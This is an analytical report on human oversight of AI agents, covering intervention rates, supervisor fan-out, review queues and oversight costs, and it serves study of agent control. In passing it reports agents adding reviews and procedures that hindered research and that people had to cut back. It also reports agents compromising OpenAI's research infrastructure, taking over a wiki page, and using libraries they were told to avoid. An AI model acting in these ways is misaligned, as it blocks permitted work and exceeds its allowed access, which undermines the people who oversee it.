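By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of agent running time) for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Until June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the researchers worked. At the August ratio, researchers who spent their whole workday supervising could give each agent-hour an average of 19 minutes, but OpenAI does not report how much of their day they spend supervising. OpenAI reported separately that the top 1% of its own daily users were regularly running more than 60 agent-hours a day by June, which leaves less than 8 minutes per agent-hour in an eight-hour day.

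OpenAI also found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, so agents were not yet doing most of this work alone. The result can't be converted into interventions per hour, because OpenAI does not say how long the agents took, and a task with one intervention counts the same as a task with twenty.

Suppose people intervened in 55 of 100 such tasks. If the agent took three hours per task and people intervened once in each of the 55, there would be 0.18 interventions per agent-hour. If the agent took one hour per task and people intervened five times in each of the 55, there would be 2.75, or 15 times as many. The time people spent is even less certain, since an intervention might be a one-line reply or an afternoon of debugging. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, including any that failed because nobody intervened.

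### What counts as an intervention

Some smaller studies count every intervention, which helps, but the result still depends on the unit of measurement. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) reports an average of 2.9 interventions per request for changes to financial software, with a median of 2. It also counts how many cycles, or rounds of work by the system or a person, each request took.

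| | Pricing platform | Client-deal platform |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per request | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Cycles per request | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Interventions per cycle | 0.45 | 0.28 |

Requests on the client-deal platform took 40% more cycles than those on the other platform but needed slightly fewer interventions, so there were 38% fewer interventions per cycle. The study suggests that the system can sometimes keep trying until it solves a problem that would otherwise need a person. This is a small piece of evidence that longer work can need less intervention per step, but the two platforms may differ in many other ways.

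Some interventions happen only once. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes a research agent for materials science, separates corrections that people turned into permanent rules from decisions they have to make in every run. One rule, for example, stops the agent from disrupting other people's work on shared processors. If the first run needs ten corrections that become rules and two decisions about direction, and the second needs only the two decisions, interventions fall from 12 to 2 even though the underlying model hasn't changed. An operator who planned for 12 per run would overestimate the long-term work. But corrections stay rare only while the agent does similar work, since a new type of experiment could need new rules.

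People also intervene when agents are too careful. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026), a case study of research on chip-design software, describes 16 selected interventions in one project. In four of them, people cut back reviews or procedures that were hindering the research. Such interventions take human time, but an operator who counted them as caught errors would overestimate how often the agent goes wrong.

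### Agents that stop after ten steps

The earlier figure that 68% of deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened comes from a survey of people who build agents, reported in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper analysed 86 systems that were in use or in pilot trials. Sixty respondents answered the question about steps, and 47% of them said their agents ran for fewer than five.

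The builders chose many of these limits themselves. In 16 of 20 detailed case studies, the team had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Teams said they limited the number of steps because problems were complex, planning was unpredictable and responses had to be quick. Some agents, including one that diagnosed faults and left the repairs to engineers, could only read data. The 68% figure therefore reflects the builders' caution and doesn't show that agents typically go wrong after ten steps.

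A step count doesn't give an oversight rate, because ten steps might take 20 seconds or an hour. Pan and colleagues collected the data between April and November 2025, when the teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3. They recruited many respondents through their own professional networks and advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

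### A week without intervention

At the other extreme, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a system of agents at Cursor that worked on a web browser for a week. The agents made about 10 million tool calls and saved up to 1,000 sets of changes an hour. Lin reports that the system needed no intervention once it started. Close supervision would have been impossible anyway, since a person who spent one minute on each set of changes would have needed almost 17 hours to read an hour of work at the peak.

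The result had several defects:

- An early version of the browser had a design that could not grow into a full browser.
- The agents used outside software libraries that they were supposed to do without.
- Some of the code could leak memory or lock up, so the team had to add tools for managing resources.
- The code always contained some errors, and Lin recommends a final round of fixes before any release.

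Lin traces the first two problems to incomplete instructions. For a later run, the team listed the libraries the agents must not use, which fixed that problem. So people did supervise the project, but between runs. They also read logs and tried several ways of organising the agents before they found one that worked.

Lin describes the error rate as small and constant, which suggests that errors did not build up over the week, but gives no measurements. The team accepted some errors because requiring every change to be perfect slowed the agents down badly. Running the agents unsupervised was good enough for a browser that the team never meant outsiders to use, but it might not be for one that stores people's passwords.

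The oversight rate for such a project depends heavily on whether it is calculated per hour of the project or per agent-hour. If people spend 40 hours preparing a one-week run with 300 agents, that comes to about 14 minutes for each hour the project runs, but only about 3 seconds per agent-hour.

### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have operated for longer than most AI agents, and their companies also employ people to help when the software is unsure. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles need remote help and how many staff provide it. Markey's office (2026) complained of a "stunning lack of transparency" in the answers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, said only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

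Waymo's reply was the most useful. The company had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. Each week, the fleet made more than 400,000 paid trips and drove more than 4 million miles. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 staff-hours a week, which gives the following rough averages.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Cars in the fleet per remote worker on duty | 43 |
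| Trips per hour of remote staff time | 34 |
| Remote staff time per trip | 1.8 minutes |
| Remote staff time per hour of driving, at an average of 15 mph | 2.6 minutes |

Staff spend less time than this giving help, because the figures include time waiting for requests and each exchange typically lasts seconds. There are also fewer than 43 cars on the road per worker at any one time, since some of the fleet is always parked.

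Waymo says software improvements have "materially reduced" its vehicles' requests for remote help per mile. It gave no numbers and treats its ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how quickly the need for staff has fallen. The total work for remote staff may still have risen as the fleet grew.

Even a published request rate would be hard to interpret. When Waymo's cars ask for help, they resolve the problem themselves in the vast majority of cases before a person answers. Companies also mean different things by remote help. Waymo's staff give advice that the car can reject, while Tesla's may take direct control at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Senator Markey's office cites an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly intervened about 30 times a day, but Waymo reported 21 disengagements for all of 2020. The two figures may count different events, but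 nobody has explained the gap.

Staffing also affects how many vehicles operate. Zoox says it will make fewer taxis available if its remote staff are too busy. A company with this policy could have a steady ratio of staff to active vehicles even when its vehicles need more help than expected.

#### Where the comparison fails

The taxi figures are good evidence that a large fleet can operate with little human time per vehicle, but much weaker evidence about agents that work for days. A growing taxi service makes more trips, but the trips don't get longer. Waymo's cars drive about 10 miles for each paid trip, and a wrong turn on one trip rarely affects the next.

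Waymo's remote staff respond to requests from the cars and do not watch them for mistakes. This works because a car usually recognises an unfamiliar situation and can pull over safely if nobody answers. But an agent that has saved a fraudster's bank details has no reason to ask for help, and if it stops halfway through a batch of payments, money may already have gone to the fraudster.

Driving failures are also easier to count. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. The company can use this measure of harm to check whether it has enough remote staff. Few operators of AI agents have an equivalent measure, because a bad line of code or a wrong payment may go unnoticed for months.

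### How the records can mislead

The work people give agents changes over time. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, according to Anthropic's June study. Suppose a debugging session needs six interventions and any other session needs three. The average number of interventions per session would then fall by about 11%, even if the agent and its users stayed the same. An operator can avoid this distortion by comparing the same type of task over time.

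Experienced users also differ from beginners in more than experience. Anthropic's figures on auto-approval, published in February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such users are unusually committed, and people who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

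In the June study, each instruction led to about 12 actions when the user seemed to be an expert in the task and 5 when they seemed to be a novice, a gap of 140%. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation and the model, the number of actions rose by 9% for each step on a five-point scale of expertise, or only about 40% from novice to expert. Much of the apparent effect of expertise may therefore come from what experts work on.

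Products change during a study as well. After Anthropic began to make auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, people would have approved fewer actions by hand even if they trusted the agent no more than before. OpenAI placed new restrictions on how agents could run after discovering in July that they had compromised its research infrastructure. Comparing interventions before and after such a change does not separate the effects of the product from those of the agent.

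#### Errors that nobody saw

The most serious gap is that usage data contain only the errors that someone noticed. An agent or tool flagged a problem in fewer than a third of Wang and colleagues' failed runs, which suggests how large this gap could be. Usage reports can also leave out serious incidents that the company knows about. Around the time OpenAI published its research figures, Fortune (2026) reported that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic now lists how well people oversee agents' actions as one of three things it wants the public to be able to track.

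An operator can estimate how many mistakes went uncaught by closely checking a random sample of finished work, including runs in which nobody intervened. Suppose people corrected 20 mistakes during 100 agent-hours, and an expert who checks a random tenth of the work finds two more. This suggests that about 20 mistakes went uncaught, so people caught half. If the operator tolerates only 5 uncaught mistakes per 100 hours, people would have had to catch 35 of the 40, so there was too little oversight. Two mistakes are too few for a reliable estimate, though, since the true number uncaught could be anywhere from about 2 to 72. Finding 20 in a sample ten times as large would narrow the range to about 12 to 31 per 100 hours.

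The operator also needs to record when each mistake happened. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures how often people intervene per action, how many steps they take themselves, and how far into a run they intervene. Interventions may cluster near the end of a run just because people check the work when it is nearly done. But if the expert's sample also shows more new mistakes per hour late in long runs, the agent probably does need closer supervision at that stage.

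## Calculating staff and cost as runs lengthen

An operator who knows how often agents fail and how many of those failures reviewers catch can work out how many people to employ. The simplest estimate comes from robotics, where researchers have spent more than 20 years studying how many machines one person can run.

### How many agents one person can supervise

The number of robots that one person can operate at once is called the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from the time a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and the time a person then needs to deal with it:

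fan-out = time alone ÷ time per interaction + 1

The agent in the earlier example fails once every 16 hours and gets a 10-minute review after every 139 minutes of work. If it pauses during the review, its fan-out is 139 ÷ 10 + 1, or 14.9, so one person could supervise at most 14 agents. The added 1 is the agent under review while the others work.

If the agent fails a quarter as often, the best gap between reviews doubles and the fan-out rises to 28.7. But a longer gap leaves the reviewer more to read. If reading each hour of work adds 3 minutes to the review, the fan-out is 9.2 for the original agent and 12.6 for the more reliable one, and it cannot exceed 21 however reliable the agent becomes.

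Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* by having people race to find ten targets in a maze with up to 18 simulated robots. People kept an average of 1.46 robots active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.94 when they could bounce off obstacles, and 5.11 when they could plan a short way ahead. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the figure for the planning robots rose to 9.09, so fan-out depends on the task as well as the machine.

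When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times as fast, the fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, because each robot got into trouble sooner. People also seemed to need about 40% more effort per interaction when they ran more of the slow robots, though this figure was calculated from the fan-out and not measured directly. Olsen and Wood think the extra effort went into monitoring the robots and switching between them.

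They had first tried to measure how long each robot could work alone by leaving it to run until it got stuck. This overestimated how long people would leave it alone, because they stepped in early when they saw trouble ahead or didn't trust the robot. An operator who uses an agent's test results to estimate the time between reviews could make the same mistake.

### When several agents need help at once

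The table allows for agents needing help at the same moment, which the fan-out formula assumes never happens. Each agent works for an average of 139 minutes before it stops and asks for help, and each request takes an average of 10 minutes. Both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions.

| Agents per supervisor | Time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for help | Agents working at any moment |
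|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 3 min | 4.6 |
| 10 | 63% | 11 min | 8.7 |
| 14 | 82% | 22 min | 11.4 |
| 20 | 97% | 57 min | 13.5 |

Going from 14 agents to 20 adds only about two working agents but more than doubles the wait for the supervisor. If the agents have paused safely, the wait only delays their work. But an agent that has gone wrong without detecting it keeps doing harm until the supervisor gets to it.

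Supervisors may also fail to notice that a machine needs them. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones. When a drone had to wait because the operator was busy with another, it waited 35 seconds on average. When the operator hadn't noticed the problem, it waited 264 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

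fan-out = time alone ÷ (time per interaction + waiting time) + 1

This lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was 36% for the most automated version, in which people dealt only with exceptions. Only three people tested each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In the agent example, an average wait of 10 minutes would lower the fan-out from 14.9 to 7.9.

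Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance was much worse when operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the queueing example, a supervisor reaches that level with about 11 agents. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo suggests that robot operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

Sharing supervisors can shorten the queue. *Shared UAV enterprise operator pooling framework (SUAVE)* (Bush, 2015) applied queueing theory to drones that share a pool of operators. If five supervisors each look after 11 agents, an agent waits 13 minutes on average, compared with about 2 minutes if the supervisors share all 55. But a shared supervisor may need time to learn what an unfamiliar agent has been doing. If that adds 3 minutes to each request, the supervisors are busy 89% of the time and the average wait rises to 9 minutes, which cancels most of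 the gain.

Software developers currently run far fewer agents than these calculations allow. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who had run several coding agents at once, and eight of them typically ran three. By the fan-out formula, three agents would fully occupy a person if each could work alone for only twice as long as an interaction takes. One developer who ran five or six described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

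Long and colleagues then built a tool that shows which agents need attention and tested it with 16 developers. With it, the developers finished short tasks 63% faster and supervised about one more agent at peak, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The study also doesn't show that they checked the extra agent's work as well as the others'.

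When people have too much to review, they tend to review it less carefully. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the limit on proper review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewer time available. If agents produce 200 outputs a day and each needs 10 minutes, proper review takes about 33 hours of reviewer time a day. Two people working eight hours each would have less than 5 minutes per output. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners whose promotions left them less time per application searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

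An operator can prevent this by slowing the agents down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum review load for each reviewer, with a separate limit for each level of risk. If the work exceeds the limit, the system should delay it, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

### Sending only exceptions to people

Economists have a similar model for companies. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, showed why it can make sense for ordinary workers to handle common problems and pass the rest to specialists. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, extend the model to AI agents. The number of workers one specialist can support is

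n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

where z is the share of problems that a worker solves alone, and h is the time one request takes the specialist, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a problem. If agents solve 90% of problems and h is 0.1, one person can support 100 agents.

| Change | Agents per person |
|---|---|
| No change | 100 |
| Agents solve 95% of problems | 200 |
| Agents solve 95%, but each remaining problem takes a person twice as long | 100 |
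| Agents solve 90% and work four times as fast | 25 |

Faster agents need more supervisors because they reach their next unsolved problem sooner, while a person still takes just as long to help. The agents also produce four times as much, so the human time per solved problem stays the same.

This arrangement works only if agents can detect when they need help. Suppose agents fail on 10% of problems but detect only half of those failures. They ask for help on 5% of problems, so one person seems able to support 200 agents, but the agents get another 5% wrong without anyone noticing. If they detected none of their failures, they would never ask for help and would seem to need no supervisor.

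The basic model also assumes that specialists can solve everything workers can, and more. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption because people and AI systems know different things and can't be ranked on a single scale. An agent may fail at something most people find easy, or pass a person a problem that the person can't solve either. In both cases, the request takes up the person's time.

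Demand for human supervisors may not rise steadily as agents improve. In Ide and Talamàs's model, agents that know as much as today's routine workers move more people into handling exceptions. Agents that know as much as today's specialists can help less knowledgeable workers in the specialists' place, so some human specialists return to routine work.

### What happens when checking is the scarce part

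Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking will limit how much useful work agents can do. In their model, the cost of checking a task is

cost to verify = wage × feedback time ÷ experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether the work was good. It can be milliseconds for a programming error or years for an investment. Catalini and colleagues include the whole delay, even if the checking is quick, because someone remains responsible for the result until its quality is known. More experience makes checking faster, but experienced people earn more. An expert who needs half the time and earns three times as much costs 50% more per check.

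A company can safely give a task to an agent only if the agent is cheaper than a person and the company can afford to check the result. Suppose agents are cheaper on 60 of 100 tasks, and the company can afford to check 40 of those, plus 10 of the tasks that people still do. If the price of computing then falls until agents are cheaper on all 100 tasks, the company can still check only 50, so the number of tasks that agents do unchecked rises from 20 to 50.

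The model also shows how checking could become more expensive over time. People gain experience through routine work or practice, and gradually lose it otherwise. If automation halves the time they spend on both, their experience eventually falls by half, and each check costs twice as much at the same wage.

These conclusions depend heavily on the model's assumptions about software. In the model, more computing power lowers the cost of doing a task but doesn't directly affect the cost of checking it, and any check that software can do, such as a unit test, counts as part of doing the task. These assumptions almost guarantee that human checking becomes the bottleneck. The model is useful for showing what happens if checking doesn't get cheaper, but it includes no measurements of whether it does. Catalini and colleagues say that better monitoring and records could shorten the feedback time.

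#### Paying for failed attempts

An operator also pays to review attempts that fail. Hamilton's Weibull curve gives the chance that an agent completes a task of a given length, so it can be used to estimate this cost. If the operator reviews each finished attempt, discards the bad ones and starts again, the average cost of a success is

cost = t × (a + r × w) × 2^((t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and k sets the shape of the curve. For each hour of t, a is the agent's cost and r is the number of hours a person spends on review, at an hourly wage of w. The last factor is the average number of attempts.

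Suppose the agent has a 40-hour horizon and costs $10 per task-hour, the review takes a fifth as long as the task, and people earn $100 an hour. Each attempt then costs $30 per task-hour, including $20 for review. Doing the work by hand would cost $100 per task-hour, so the agent is cheaper if it needs fewer than 3.3 attempts on average. The table shows the longest task for which the agent is cheaper.

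| Shape k | Longest worthwhile task | If the agent's work were free | If the agent's horizon doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (falling hazard) | 88 hours | 133 hours | 176 hours |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 69 hours | 93 hours | 139 hours |
| 1.3 (rising hazard) | 61 hours | 76 hours | 122 hours |

Even an agent that costs nothing to run isn't worth using on very long tasks, because people spend too much time reviewing failed attempts. Doubling the horizon helps more than making the agent free, because it reduces both the number of attempts and the number of reviews. The prices are only illustrative.

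Checking partway through reduces review time much further. With a constant hazard rate, an 80-hour task takes an average of four attempts and 64 hours of human review. If the operator can split the task into eight 10-hour parts and approve each before the next begins, average review time falls to 19 hours. Both figures assume that reviewers catch every failure and that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. Guy's finding that agents fail repeatedly on the same workflows suggests that retries often help less than these figures imply.

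#### A larger share of a smaller bill

Oversight can take fewer minutes and still become a larger part of the cost. In the earlier example, a person spends 4.3 minutes reviewing each agent-hour, which costs $7.22 at $100 an hour. If the agent fails a quarter as often, the review time halves and costs $3.61. Oversight's share of the total cost then depends on how the agent's price changes.

| | Agent cost per hour | Oversight cost per hour | Oversight share |
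|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | $20 | $7.22 | 27% |
| Better agent, much cheaper | $2 | $3.61 | 64% |
| Better agent, same price | $20 | $3.61 | 15% |
| Better agent, twice the price | $40 | $3.61 | 8% |

Oversight's share of the cost rises whenever the agent's price falls by a larger percentage than the oversight cost. In the second row, the share more than doubles even though the operator pays half as much for oversight. A rising share is therefore not evidence that agents need more supervision.

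### Combining failures, detection and stakes

The square-root rule for timing reviews, adjusted for failures that reviewers miss, gives the oversight rate:

oversight rate = √(c × λ × ℓ × (1/d − 1/2)) + reading time

As before, c is the fixed time per review, λ is the failure rate, ℓ is the human work that each undetected hour adds, and d is the detection rate. The table applies three changes in turn to the agent that fails every 16 hours. The third column shows the review time that minimises the total of review and losses, and the last shows the review time that keeps losses at the original 4.3 minutes per agent-hour. Neither column includes reading time.

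| Change, added to those above it | Best gap between reviews | Review with the lowest total cost | Review that keeps losses at 4.3 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, perfect detection | 2.3 hours | 4.3 min | 4.3 min |
| The agent fails a quarter as often | 4.6 hours | 2.2 min | 1.1 min |
| Reviewers catch 40% of failures | 2.3 hours | 4.3 min | 4.3 min |
| Each undetected hour costs four times as much | 1.2 hours | 8.7 min | 17.3 min |

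The fall in detection from 100% to 40% exactly cancels the benefit of the better agent. If the operator then trusts the agent with work that is four times as sensitive, the required review time doubles from its starting level, or quadruples if losses must not grow. An agent can therefore become much more reliable and still need more oversight per hour.

In the last row, losses under the cheapest schedule have doubled to 8.7 minutes per agent-hour, which an operator with a fixed limit on losses can't accept.

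The true requirement could be far higher than either column shows if reviewers keep missing the same failures.

### Three projections

The next table shows the same agent over four doublings of its time horizon, which would take a little over a year at the rate Faisal reported, one doubling every 3.6 months. Each doubling halves the failure rate, detection is perfect, and the agent's speed stays the same. In the second column, nothing else changes. In the third, the operator trusts the agent with more sensitive work, so the cost of an undetected hour doubles each time the horizon does. In the last two columns, the cost of an undetected hour is fixed again, but the operator starts with 10 agents and doubles their number each time the horizon doubles.

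| Time horizon | Fixed stakes: minutes per agent-hour | Growing stakes: minutes per agent-hour | Number of agents | Total minutes per hour, all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.3 | 4.3 | 10 | 43 |
| 2 times | 3.1 | 4.3 | 20 | 61 |
| 4 times | 2.2 | 4.3 | 40 | 87 |
| 8 times | 1.5 | 4.3 | 80 | 122 |
| 16 times | 1.1 | 4.3 | 160 | 173 |

If the stakes stay fixed, the oversight rate falls by three quarters. If they double each time, the rate does not fall, and if they quadrupled each time, it would rise to 17.3 minutes.

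If each agent needs a quarter as much oversight but operators run 16 times as many agents, total oversight quadruples. Total review time falls only if the number of agents grows by less than about 41% each time the horizon doubles. Operators may well exceed that, because needing less oversight per agent gives them a reason to run more agents.

Reading time makes the growth steeper. If people also spend 3 minutes reading each hour of work, oversight falls only from 7.3 to 4.1 minutes per hour of work, and the total for all agents rises from 73 to 653 minutes per hour. If the agents run day and night, and supervisors work 40 hours a week and are busy at most 70% of that time, the operator would need about 7 supervisors at the start and 65 after four doublings. Each supervisor would cover more agents, but the payroll would be nine times as large.

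### Which inputs change the answer

Doubling the failure rate, the fixed time per review or the cost of an undetected hour increases review time by 41%. Reading time is outside the square root, so doubling it doubles that part of the work. The next table starts with a 16-fold improvement in the time horizon and changes one other input at a time. Before the improvement, the agent needed 7.3 minutes of oversight per hour, including reading.

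| Other change | Minutes per agent-hour, including reading |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1 |
| Reviewers catch 40% of failures | 5.2 |
| The fixed part of each review takes four times as long | 5.2 |
| Each undetected hour costs 16 times as much | 7.3 |
| Each undetected hour costs 64 times as much | 11.7 |
| The agent works four times as fast | 16.3 |
| Software cuts reading to 30 seconds per agent-hour | 1.6 |

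Lower detection rates or longer reviews reduce the benefit of the better agent, but neither reverses it on its own in these examples. A large enough rise in the stakes does reverse it, and so does greater speed, because a faster agent makes more mistakes per hour, does more harm before anyone notices and produces more to read. But the human time for each piece of work stays the same, so an operator who pays for finished work would see no increase from speed alone.

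Once failures are rare, most oversight time is spent reading. After the 16-fold improvement, cutting failures by another factor of four would save half a minute per agent-hour, while halving the reading time would save a minute and a half.

The 3 minutes could be far too short for coding agents. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute and that a focused person reads 20 to 40. An agent that wrote at that speed for 3 minutes of every hour would produce 10 to 30 minutes of reading. Someone who read all of it could supervise only a few agents, however rarely they failed.

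An operator can measure most of these inputs by timing reviews and planting errors. The cost of an undetected hour is harder to estimate, especially for rare disasters, and it can change the answer completely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that almost all the human oversight studies it uses predate long-running agents, so the 70% limit on busy time is best treated as a starting point.

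### When the law sets a minimum

The law can require more oversight than any of these calculations would. Suppose it requires a person to approve every loan refusal, and an agent proposes six an hour. If a proper review takes 2 minutes, the agent needs at least 12 minutes of human time per hour, even if it never makes a mistake. The operator has to provide the greater of the legal minimum and the calculated amount.

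How the work grows depends on what the oversight duty requires. Approving every decision takes more time as agents get faster or more numerous. Keeping one qualified person on call takes the same time for one agent or a hundred, until that person has too many requests to handle. Auditing the system once a year takes less time per hour of operation the more the agent runs.

The operator also has to allow enough time for each required review. If the lender doubles the number of agents without hiring more reviewers, each refusal gets half as much attention. *Flow-by-Flow* warns that oversight then becomes nominal, with people still formally responsible for decisions they have no time to examine.
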